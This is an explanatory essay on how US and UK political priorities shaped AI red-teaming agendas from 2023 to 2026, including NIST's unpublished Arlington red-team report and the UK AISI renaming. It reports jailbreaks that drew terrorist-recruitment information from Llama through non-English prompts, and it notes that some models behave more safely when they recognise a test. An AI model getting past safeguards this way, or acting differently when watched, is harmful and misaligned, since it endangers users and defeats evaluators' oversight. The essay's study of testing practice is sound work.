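# How political priorities shape which AI risks get red-teamed

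## What red-teaming is, and who decides what it looks for

Red-teaming an AI system means probing it on purpose, as an adversary or a careless user might, to find harmful behavior or weaknesses. The practice grew out of cybersecurity, where firms have long paid people to break into their own networks, but AI red-teaming covers a wider range of problems. The taxonomy in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) starts with ordinary security holes in the software around a model. It then moves out to technical faults specific to models, such as those that sometimes let an attacker work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. The outermost layer covers harms that depend on people and society. A network specialist can test the innermost layer alone, but the outer layers may require experts from other fields, such as a virologist.

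In a red-teaming session, a tester might ask a chatbot for help making a poison and get a refusal. The tester then asks again as a worried parent, then in Portuguese, then splits the request into a dozen harmless-looking questions, and records which version worked and how harmful the answer was.

A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key. Every model gets the same set, so the scores are easy to compare. Red teams give up some of that comparability to adapt to the system they are testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they can design custom inputs to bring out worst-case behavior, but their results also vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. "Evaluation" covers both methods and means any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Red Teaming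 AI Red Teaming* (2025) records a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and criteria of red-team exercises, and a worry that some are mostly for show.

Developers do much of this work on their own products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) bases its advice on the work of Microsoft's in-house team on more than a hundred products. But in-house testing often comes late. People interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described red-teaming as "the last pass", done when development is largely finished and any serious finding means expensive rework.

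Governments test too, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Contractors and academics also contribute. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests that a government builds itself, tests it builds with contractors, tests that outside groups build with grants, and tests that AI companies build. The American center depends on the companies' consent. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that it has voluntary agreements with xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI.

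### Six places to steer a test

A model can fail in far more ways than any team has time to test, so someone has to decide which risks the team tests, on which models, with how much effort, and how it reports the results. These choices make up the testing agenda. A government can try to change the agenda through the legal mandate, funding and staffing, the list of risks, the choice of models, the design and scoring of tests, or the publication of results.

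The mandate defines a testing body's purpose, and it need not come from a new AI statute. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already authorizes agencies to evaluate more rigorously. But a mandate can also become the limit of what a body tests. The interviews in *Organization Matters* suggest that organizations with regulatory duties tend to do only the minimum testing that outside authorities require, in one case by working from lists of sensitive keywords. Anything the authority leaves off such a list may well go untested.

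Budgets also shape what gets tested, but less visibly, because officials rarely name a risk when they cut funding. A lab that loses its two biologists still has biological weapons in its mandate but can no longer do much about them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice published by France's evaluation institute, INESIA, for testers who are short of time, computing power and expertise. They should first ask what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This is sensible, but it gives testers with few resources little reason to look for a risk on which no ministry has a decision pending. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developers or users set and they cannot readily stop it, could be one such risk.

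Most teams work from a written taxonomy of harms, which they use to organize their attacks and sort their findings. They try to cover what *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls the whole "harm surface" of a system. If someone removes a category from the taxonomy, the attacks under it tend to drop out of the plan, even if nobody forbids them.

Someone then chooses which models to test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, often get limited access, limited information and little time. Testers don't need the developer's permission to examine open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Open-weight models are therefore the easiest to examine, and a large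 number of bad results about them may reflect that convenience as much as their quality.

Choices about design and scoring also affect what a test finds. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government testing bodies whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. It doesn't cover red-teaming, but its main advice still applies. Evaluators should settle their purpose and define what they are measuring before they start, because the purpose shapes every later step, including scoring and reporting. They should use the same criteria and the same graders for every model's answers. Prompts are harder to standardize, because a prompt that suits one model may badly understate what another can do. But a tester who tunes the prompts for one model and leaves the other on default settings can produce different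 scores for two equally capable systems. NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading pulls evaluators toward testing whatever a machine can score.

The last decision is what to publish. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, favors maximum transparency by default. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, it recommends that evaluators state their intent, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It also recommends that they withhold weapons-related questions and answers, working attack techniques, and test questions that could leak into a later model's training data. There are good reasons to withhold this material, but officials could use the same reasons to hide an embarrassing report, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. As a partial remedy, ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a test even when its contents stay private.

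### What an untested risk looks like

Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has a flaw that appears in 1 of every 200 attempts to trigger it. Call that rate q, so q = 0.005, and let n be the number of attempts. One attempt misses the flaw with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of seeing the flaw at least once is

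1 − (1 − q)^n

Testers have about a 95% chance of finding the flaw with 600 attempts and about a 26% chance with 60. If they make no attempts, they won't find any flaw, however common it is.

Suppose the team has 660 attempts to find two such flaws, each in a different area of risk. If it splits the attempts evenly, it has about an 81% chance of finding each flaw. If a manager moves 270 attempts from one area to the other, the chance rises to 95% in the area that gains attempts and falls to 26% in the area that loses them. The team will then probably miss the flaw in the neglected area, even though nobody has banned a topic or altered a result.

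The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Six hundred rewordings of the same trick are closer to one attempt than to six hundred, so the true chance can be much lower than the formula gives. A good tester who learns from each failure can do better than it predicts. Also, q describes the tester's attempts, and a real attacker may know a better method. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), tests of this kind give a lower bound on what a model can do, and they can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, adds that some models can tell a test from real use and may behave more safely in the test. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognized a test, q would be zero in the laboratory, and more attempts that the model could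 recognize as tests would find nothing.

Even a clean result from 600 attempts is only limited evidence, and making no attempts provides none. The two are easy to confuse on paper, because a report with no findings about bioweapons reads the same whether the model is harmless or nobody tested for that risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that failing to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly when the red team had little access or few resources. An official can therefore keep a danger out of the record without falsifying anything, by making sure nobody tests for it.

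### Politicization and capture

Intelligence agencies have struggled with politicization for decades, and the scholars who study them have developed most of the useful vocabulary for it. Here, politicization means bending an assessment, or the choice of what to assess, to suit a political preference rather than the evidence. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), by the political scientist Joshua Rovner, defines it more narrowly, as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. Rovner cites a similar definition by Richard Betts of Columbia University, "the shaping of analytical conclusions to conform to policy predispositions". Both definitions concern conclusions. *The Perils of Politicization*, by Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, also covers the choice of questions.

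The most familiar form of political influence is direct pressure on findings. During the Vietnam War, American commanders wanted enemy numbers that showed progress. The intelligence estimate kept the total below their preferred ceiling by excluding certain militias from its definition of enemy strength. Pillar notes that the militias were still mentioned in the footnotes and back pages. An AI tester could do much the same by redefining what counts as a failure. Leaders can also avoid arguments over findings by appointing someone likely to agree with them. *Intelligence, Politicization, and the Russia Probe* (Rovner, 2017) calls this "manipulation by appointment", a tactic that critics accused Ronald Reagan of using when he put his campaign manager, William Casey, in charge of American intelligence.

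Open pressure on analysts is uncommon because it is risky for the person applying it and fairly easy to recognize. Indirect pressure needs no order, because analysts can tell what their leaders want from speeches, meetings, and who gets promoted. Managers ask harder questions about unwelcome drafts and send them back more often, and after a while analysts soften such drafts or stop writing them. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said that his investigators had asked over 250 analysts about pressure before the Iraq war and found none. Pillar, one of those analysts, replied in PBS's *Former CIA Official Derides Pre-War Intelligence* that politicization is "much more subtle". His claim is hard to refute but also hard to prove, because nobody can rerun the same analysis under a different president, and so hardly any case of indirect pressure is proved.

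The remaining route for political influence is the choice of questions, and it is probably the most important one for AI testing. An intelligence service can investigate only a small fraction of possible topics, so for Pillar, selecting the questions can matter as much as shaping the answers. When a leader keeps asking about one suspicion, the agency keeps sending material about it, and the leader may take the amount of material as evidence for the suspicion. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), a former CIA analyst's account, classifies repeated requests and chosen questions as indirect pressure. Steering the questions deserves its own category here because it can bias the collection of tests as a whole even when each test is honest.

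Rovner argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies, even though they could easily ignore them, because the agencies have a reputation for objectivity and access to secrets. A leader who has publicly committed to a contested policy wants that credibility behind it. A government laboratory with privileged access to unreleased models could support a policy in a similar way.

Capture is the slower, institutional version, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of those it should judge or of a faction in power. Industry capture is the more familiar kind. A testing center that needs companies' permission to examine their current and future models has a reason to soften its reports. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer for roughly this reason, though disclosure tells readers about the dependence without ending it. Under government capture, the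 center serves the ruling party by finding fault where the party wants it and avoiding the party's favorite projects. The sign of either kind is a pattern that persists across reports and staff, since one politicized report does not prove capture.

### When officials should choose

There is a strong case that elected officials, not testers, should set the red-teaming agenda. No experiment can determine how many hours a government should spend on a small chance of an engineered epidemic and how many on a chatbot that gives worse advice to the poor. That is a judgment about what matters, and voters can remove officials who make it badly. In 1969, Richard Nixon told a room of intelligence officers to separate facts from opinions in their briefings, because "I'm the only one who has to run". *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) recounts this along with a case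 that supports his view. In the late 1960s, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, even as contrary evidence piled up. A later CIA history found that some of them had been determined not to give the Pentagon an excuse to widen the war. Experts have political preferences too, so if officials don't set the priorities, testers will set them according to their own.

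To be useful, agencies also need guidance from policymakers on where to look, and work that addresses no one's question goes unread. The political scientist Robert Jervis remarked that it is "easy to keep intelligence pure when it is irrelevant" (quoted in The American Interest's 2007 review of a book by Betts).

The democratic argument is weakest on accountability. Voters can judge a roads budget by the potholes, but a decision not to test removes the evidence that would show it was wrong, at least until something goes badly wrong in the world. Outsiders can fill some of this gap with their own tests, but only on models they can access. The argument therefore holds only if people can see what was chosen, and it justifies political control only over what gets tested, not over the findings. Warner reports Betts's view that it is useful to present intelligence in a way that engages policymakers'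 concerns, but that policy must never determine the judgment itself. *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts, 2025) extends the same separation of expertise from loyalty to technical analysis outside the intelligence agencies.

Motives are a poor guide to which side of the line a decision falls on. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent many back. He said he was raising standards. Some analysts thought he was holding out for more hawkish conclusions, and Rovner uses the episode to show how hard it is for an outsider to tell. Politicians also throw the charge of politicization at each other for advantage. A working test does better to rely on things that outsiders can check, and four questions cover most of it:

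- Is the choice open? Officials should announce which risks they are adding and dropping, even if the test questions stay secret.
- Is it reasoned? They should give grounds that a critic could dispute, such as evidence of harm or a stated view of which harms matter most.
- Does it apply evenly? Comparable models should face the same tests and the same scoring, whoever made them.
- Is it separate from the finding? Whoever picks the question should have no hand in the answer, or in whether an unwelcome answer comes out.

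Suppose a minister moves half of a laboratory's staff from testing AI models for discrimination to testing whether they can assist cyberattacks. The minister announces the change, cites a run of AI-assisted break-ins as the reason, has the staff test every comparable model, and lets them publish what they find. This priority is legitimate, even if opponents are right to think it foolish. Now suppose the minister gives no evidence for the change, the staff learn of it from a line in the budget, they may test only a rival country's models, and the minister's office contacts them whenever a draft looks awkward. That minister has failed on all four counts, even if cyberattacks were the bigger danger.

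## The American list of AI risks, 2023 to 2025, and a red-team report left unpublished

The official US list of AI risks changed with the presidency. The earlier list dates from October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Its definition of AI red-teaming listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" first among the flaws to look for and the risk of misuse last. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) called the order "sprawling", and some of the order's testing provisions were much stronger than others.

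The strictest provisions dealt with national security. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry, to make companies report on their largest models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Until then, a company that chose not to test for bioweapons had no results to report on them.

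The provisions on social harms were weaker. Biden asked the White House budget office to recommend ways for agencies to test generative AI for discriminatory, misleading and inflammatory outputs, and for sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. The order's opening principles linked these provisions to the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights".

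### NIST's twelve risks

Biden also gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its general AI risk framework of 2023, this time for generative AI. The result was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and usually known by its number, AI 600-1. Companies can use it or ignore it. It lists twelve risks:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
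2. Confabulation: false statements that a model presents with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement to self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks or misuse of personal information.
5. Environmental impacts: damage from the heavy use of computing resources.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
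7. Human-AI configuration: unhealthy relations between people and systems, such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement.
8. Information integrity: content that blurs fact and fiction, and large disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security: easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including child sexual abuse material.
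12. Value chain and component integration: third-party parts or data that nobody can trace or has properly vetted.

The list in NIST's profile leaves out loss of control. Biden's order had treated a model's ability to evade human oversight through deception as one of three marks of a dangerous system, alongside help with CBRN weapons and with cyberattacks. NIST dropped the risk while Biden was still president, because it confined its list to risks with an existing evidence base and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems.

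NIST didn't apply that rule very strictly to the first item. The profile cites recent research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. NIST kept the risk in the profile anyway and recommended monitoring it as the tools improved.

NIST also founded the US AI Safety Institute to continue the order's work. The institute made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described as the first of their kind. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National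 Institutes of Health. They planned joint red-teaming on nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, but didn't name bias or misinformation. So even before Biden left office, the government's joint testing was mostly about weapons and hacking, and the wider list of harms remained in NIST's voluntary guidance and in a separate program called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI).

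### The objection that the list was political

Republicans in the next administration argued that parts of this agenda were politics presented as safety. Donald Trump was the most blunt in July 2025, when he signed an order against "woke" AI in government contracts and said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models (Michigan Public, 2025). The administration also argued, more calmly, that government policy should not interfere with free speech and that the AI the government buys should reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas".

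One reasonable objection to testing a model for misinformation is that somebody has to decide what is true, even on subjects where experts are divided or later change their minds. A developer who wants a good score then has a reason to make the model refuse or hedge on those subjects. In this way, the government can influence what a chatbot tells people without passing a rule about speech. Testing for bias raises a similar problem, because the tester has to decide which differences between groups are unfair. NIST partly conceded this in a footnote to the profile, where it warned that the right baseline is hard to establish and that people may disagree about when a disparity amounts to a harm. To avoid the dispute, NIST chose examples in which a person ended up worse off than they would have been without an AI system.

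The objection is weaker as a case for dropping these subjects altogether. Biden's order partly addressed unlawful discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing, where a tester can take the standard from existing law. A tester can also check for disinformation campaigns without ruling on every disputed fact, for example by seeing whether a model will write a thousand fake eyewitness accounts of an event the tester made up. The argument about baselines and truth supports narrower definitions, which the people who tried to use NIST's list also wanted.

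### Thirty testers in Arlington

The red-teaming exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, had first held an online qualifying round with NIST's ARIA program. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organizers' account, reports that any adult living in the United States could enter and that 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three language models in three deliberately mild scenarios. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant get facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal endings, which stood in for information a system should not disclose.

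The organizers drew the Arlington testers from the 30 highest scorers, though press coverage put the number at around 40. One of them, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote about the event in *Red Teaming 2*. The testers met staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office, along with engineers from Microsoft and Meta. This tester was surprised by how often ordinary, well-chosen language got past the safeguards without a technical attack.

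Four companies had applied to have their systems attacked, and the organizers selected them using set criteria. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies the targets as Meta's open-weight model Llama, the AI modeling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns. Two teams of testers tried to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether AI 600-1, the government's list of risks, was useful as a guide to red-teaming.

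The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They got Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They got other systems to reveal personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. The Llama result suggests that some safeguards worked poorly outside English, a weakness that an English-only benchmark would have missed.

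The figure of 139 counts successes, and without the number of attempts nobody can turn it into a failure rate or say which of the four systems was safest. It also counts a trivial trick the same as a serious one. Most of the specific attacks are probably useless by now, since developers have replaced the models of 2024 several times.

The testers reportedly found some of the categories in NIST's list too vague to use. The organizers likewise consider popular risk lists too broad to apply until someone adapts them to a particular setting. NIST's "human-AI configuration" category, for example, covers people who trust a system too much, trust it too little, or become emotionally attached to it. A tester with one afternoon to examine a video avatar generator has to decide which of these problems to look for and what would count as a failure. Another tester may well decide differently, so their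 scores would depend on those decisions as much as on the product.

This criticism and the Republican one share the complaint that NIST had named some social harms without defining them precisely enough. A published report would have given the next administration evidence for rewriting those categories and given the list's defenders evidence about which ones worked.

### Why the report stayed private

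NIST did not publish the report. The same tester said so in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that it was January 2025 at the time and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions". According to The Decoder, citing a WIRED investigation, several people familiar with the matter said NIST had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment.

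If these people are right, officials made the decision before Trump took office, and nobody has produced an order from his team. The officials would have guessed what their next superiors wanted and acted on the guess. This would be an unusually pure case of the indirect pressure that Pillar described among intelligence analysts, because the people whose displeasure mattered could not yet punish anyone.

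One participant suspected that the report was withheld out of hostility to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Another theory is that the government's attention had shifted to weapons of mass destruction. The strongest evidence against a purely partisan explanation comes from a former NIST staff member, who said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden and likened the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If that is accurate, the report might have gone unpublished whoever won the election. The four companies had volunteered their products, so officials who wanted more volunteers had a reason to be careful about publishing, though no one has said that this played a part.

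NIST still published some red-teaming work in those weeks. According to a NIST slide deck (2026), the AI Safety Institute released a technical post in January 2025 about agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that an AI agent then follows. The post dealt with computer security, which neither party objected to. A single post from another part of NIST doesn't prove that the Arlington report went unpublished because of its subject, but it does show that the change of government hadn't stopped all publication.

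Most likely, fear of the new administration added to an existing reluctance. The evidence for this fear is anonymous recollections, and only NIST's internal records could show how much the fear mattered. The organizers returned to the exercise in a paper for a workshop at the same conference in October 2025. They named NIST as the partner in the qualifying round but called the partner in Arlington only "undisclosed".

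### The changes of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring companies to report their red-team results. The institute survived, but for a while its future looked doubtful. In February, Fortune (2025) discussed possible deep staff cuts and noted that they would fit badly with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

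The agenda itself first changed in March, when the institute sent its research partners a revised cooperative agreement. According to Fast Feed's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, the new version no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills the institute sought. The institute instead asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and put a new emphasis on America coming first. It also dropped work on tools for tracing the origin of content and labeling AI-made material. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

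An agreement like this shows universities and companies what the government wants from them, so they can plan their projects accordingly, though it doesn't forbid anyone to test for unfairness. By March 2026, NIST counted more than 290 organizations under its AI consortium's research agreement. The new wording also has the weakness that Republicans had found in the old, since "ideological bias" is at least as hard to define as "misinformation". A tester needs some idea of the political center before measuring how far a model is from it.

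On June 3, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and foreign systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' models, and oppose foreign regulation the administration considered burdensome.

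Lutnick's list of "demonstrable" risks differs from NIST's 2024 list, even though NIST had applied a similar standard when it left out speculative risks. NIST reported in 2024 that research had found little added danger from chatbots in biological attacks, while Biden's order described discrimination by AI systems as something that had already happened. Models improved between July 2024 and June 2025, which strengthened the case for testing biology and could justify more effort there, but this gives no reason to treat discrimination as less demonstrable than before. Lutnick's list makes more sense as a judgment that national security matters most. Elected officials are entitled to make that judgment, but calling the risks "demonstrable" presents a choice of values as a scientific finding.

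Some outsiders saw more continuity than change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He had a point about the institute's own testing, since the TRAINS task force kept running after the name change and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

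The White House went further on July 23 with its AI Action Plan. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework. It also calls for much new testing. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Several agencies were to organize a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

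The Decoder finds it ironic that the hackathon is exactly the kind of exercise whose results NIST had just kept private, but the two match only partly. The hackathon would suit the testers who got cyberattack advice out of a chatbot, but disinformation and emotional dependence, which were also tested in Arlington, don't clearly fit under any of its four headings.

### Kept, added and dropped

The table compares the order and the NIST profile with the main documents of 2025. "Dropped" means that officials removed the subject or ordered its removal, not that they banned studying it.

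| Risk | Biden's order and NIST's profile, 2023–24 | March agreement, Lutnick's statement and Action Plan, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | In both | In Lutnick's statement and the plan | Kept |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In both | In the plan; not among Lutnick's examples | Kept |
| Cyberattacks and security flaws | In both | In Lutnick's statement and the plan | Kept |
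| Loss of control | In the order; absent from the profile | Plan backs research on controlling AI; not among Lutnick's examples | Kept mainly as research |
| Deepfakes and labeling of AI content | Order covers labeling and sexual images; profile covers abusive images | Agreement drops labeling; plan supports tests of deepfake detection for the courts | Partly kept |
| Discrimination and unfair bias | In both | Agreement drops "AI fairness"; plan removes DEI from the framework | Dropped |
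| Misinformation | Order covers misleading outputs; profile covers information integrity | Plan removes it from the framework | Dropped |
| Environmental damage | In the profile | Plan removes climate change from the framework | Dropped |
| Confabulation, over-reliance, copyright | In the profile | No order to remove them, and no priority for testing them | Left in place |
| "Ideological bias" in American models | Absent | In the agreement and the plan's rules for government purchases | Added |
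| Chinese censorship and propaganda in models | Absent | In the plan | Added |
| Backdoors in adversaries' models | Absent as a separate item | In Lutnick's statement and the plan | Added |

The loss of discrimination and misinformation from the list matters more to red-teaming than the loss of the environmental entry, because testers can't measure a data center's electricity use by prompting a chatbot. Political bias became a bigger subject, and ideas about whose bias mattered changed. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for collaborators, listed work on cyber capabilities, chemistry, biology and the red-teaming of AI agents, along with "measuring foreign political bias in models". Its examples did not include unfair treatment of job applicants or patients.

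The White House made its changes to the framework far more openly than NIST handled the Arlington report. Anyone could read which three subjects the White House wanted removed and could criticize the choice. The plan gives only general reasons for it, free speech and American values, and cites no test that the old wording had distorted or model that it had made worse.

### A revision still in progress

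As of late 2026, NIST has not published the revised framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page carries the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" and still lists AI 600-1, with its twelve risks. The resource center that hosts NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) cites the Action Plan's instruction and describes a new version as "in progress", but still posts the old text. In March 2026, eight months after the instruction, NIST's slides listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead".

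NIST can change its wording quickly when ordered to. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order on "super intelligence", and by the next day NIST had a page online that used the new term almost everywhere it would once have written "artificial intelligence". Revising the framework is harder because NIST built the original through workshops, drafts and public comments, and deleting "misinformation" leaves open what companies should do about the problem the word described. NIST has not explained the delay in revising it, so the delay may also be deliberate.

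The old text still has some value, since a company that wants to test its chatbot for discrimination can download a federal document that recommends such testing. But the government changed its own priorities before revising the text. By March 2026, CAISI's testing program covered general capabilities, cyber, chemistry and biology, agent security, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Another part of NIST was still running ARIA, which was meant to help organizations evaluate the effects of their systems.

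NIST staff will have less to appeal to if they object to the next withheld report. *Science Agencies Pull 'Political Interference' Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (McKenzie, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation had deleted references to the dangers of political interference from their official science policies.

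## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Britain removed bias from its testing agenda in February 2025, a few weeks before the American institute sent its partners the new wording on "ideological bias". The British case is easier to check because UK AISI has published enough work under both names to compare the two periods.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the government's promise to test new models for every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* listed four areas of work: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. In February 2024, the institute announced that Chris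 Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would direct its work on societal impacts.

On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

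Kyle spoke in Munich the same week as the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing declaration. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the renaming as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump.

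The evidence that Britain renamed its institute to please Washington is the date and the similar vocabulary. Nobody has produced a request from Washington, and Britain made the change almost four months before the Americans renamed their institute. Part of Kyle's letter also fits the theory badly. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so he kept loss of control among the risks, while the American commerce secretary later left it out of his examples. A government that wanted to please Washington could still have written such a letter.

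### Two accounts of the change

Ministers presented the new name as a better label for the same work. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), Kyle said that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He added that its work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", a point close to the American objection about who sets the baseline.

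Kyle also said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. He did not say either program would test frontier models. The institute could examine such models before release, so moving the subject to a grant scheme probably meant no British official would check them for bias at that stage.

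Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research body in London, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and argued that the government had promised to tackle such harms through the institute. That promise is on record and is the main problem with the ministers' account. Meyer notes that Sunak had asked the institute to examine how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and that the institute had invited grant applications on those topics.

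Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, another research institute, welcomed signs that UK AISI might examine the use of frontier models in defense, where attackers could exploit a model's weaknesses or extract sensitive data from it. But she feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. She did not complain that the institute had dropped bias from its work. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, had announced both the renaming and a new agreement with Anthropic.

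Kyle told Parliament which subjects he was setting aside. He justified the additions by citing a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the capabilities that matter most to national security, and promised to apply the tests evenly to models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He explained less fully why he was dropping the other subjects. Growing danger from cyberattacks may justify moving staff from bias to cybersecurity, but Kyle did not say that any staff had been working on bias, and if the institute's work was not going to change, there were no such staff to move.

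### The work under both names

The AI Security Institute's blog posts, which it lists back to February 2024, are a rough test of the two accounts. The list has 25 posts from before the change and 72 from March 2025 to late October 2026. The table sorts them by main subject, based on their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | Before: 25 posts | After: 72 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 |
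| Other effects on society | 1 | 4 |
| Persuasion and other influence on people | 1 | 4 |
| Cyberattack and defense | 1 | 9 |
| Biology, chemistry and laboratory science | 1 | 2 |
| Fraud, child abuse material and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Safeguards and ways around them | 1 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 18 |
| Several subjects, methods, tools, partnerships and news | 18 | 26 |

The zero in the "before" column supports the ministers. While Sunak's broad mission was still in force, the institute published no post whose title or summary mentions bias. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and the strength of safeguards. On this evidence, Kyle mostly dropped a promise to work on bias rather than an existing program.

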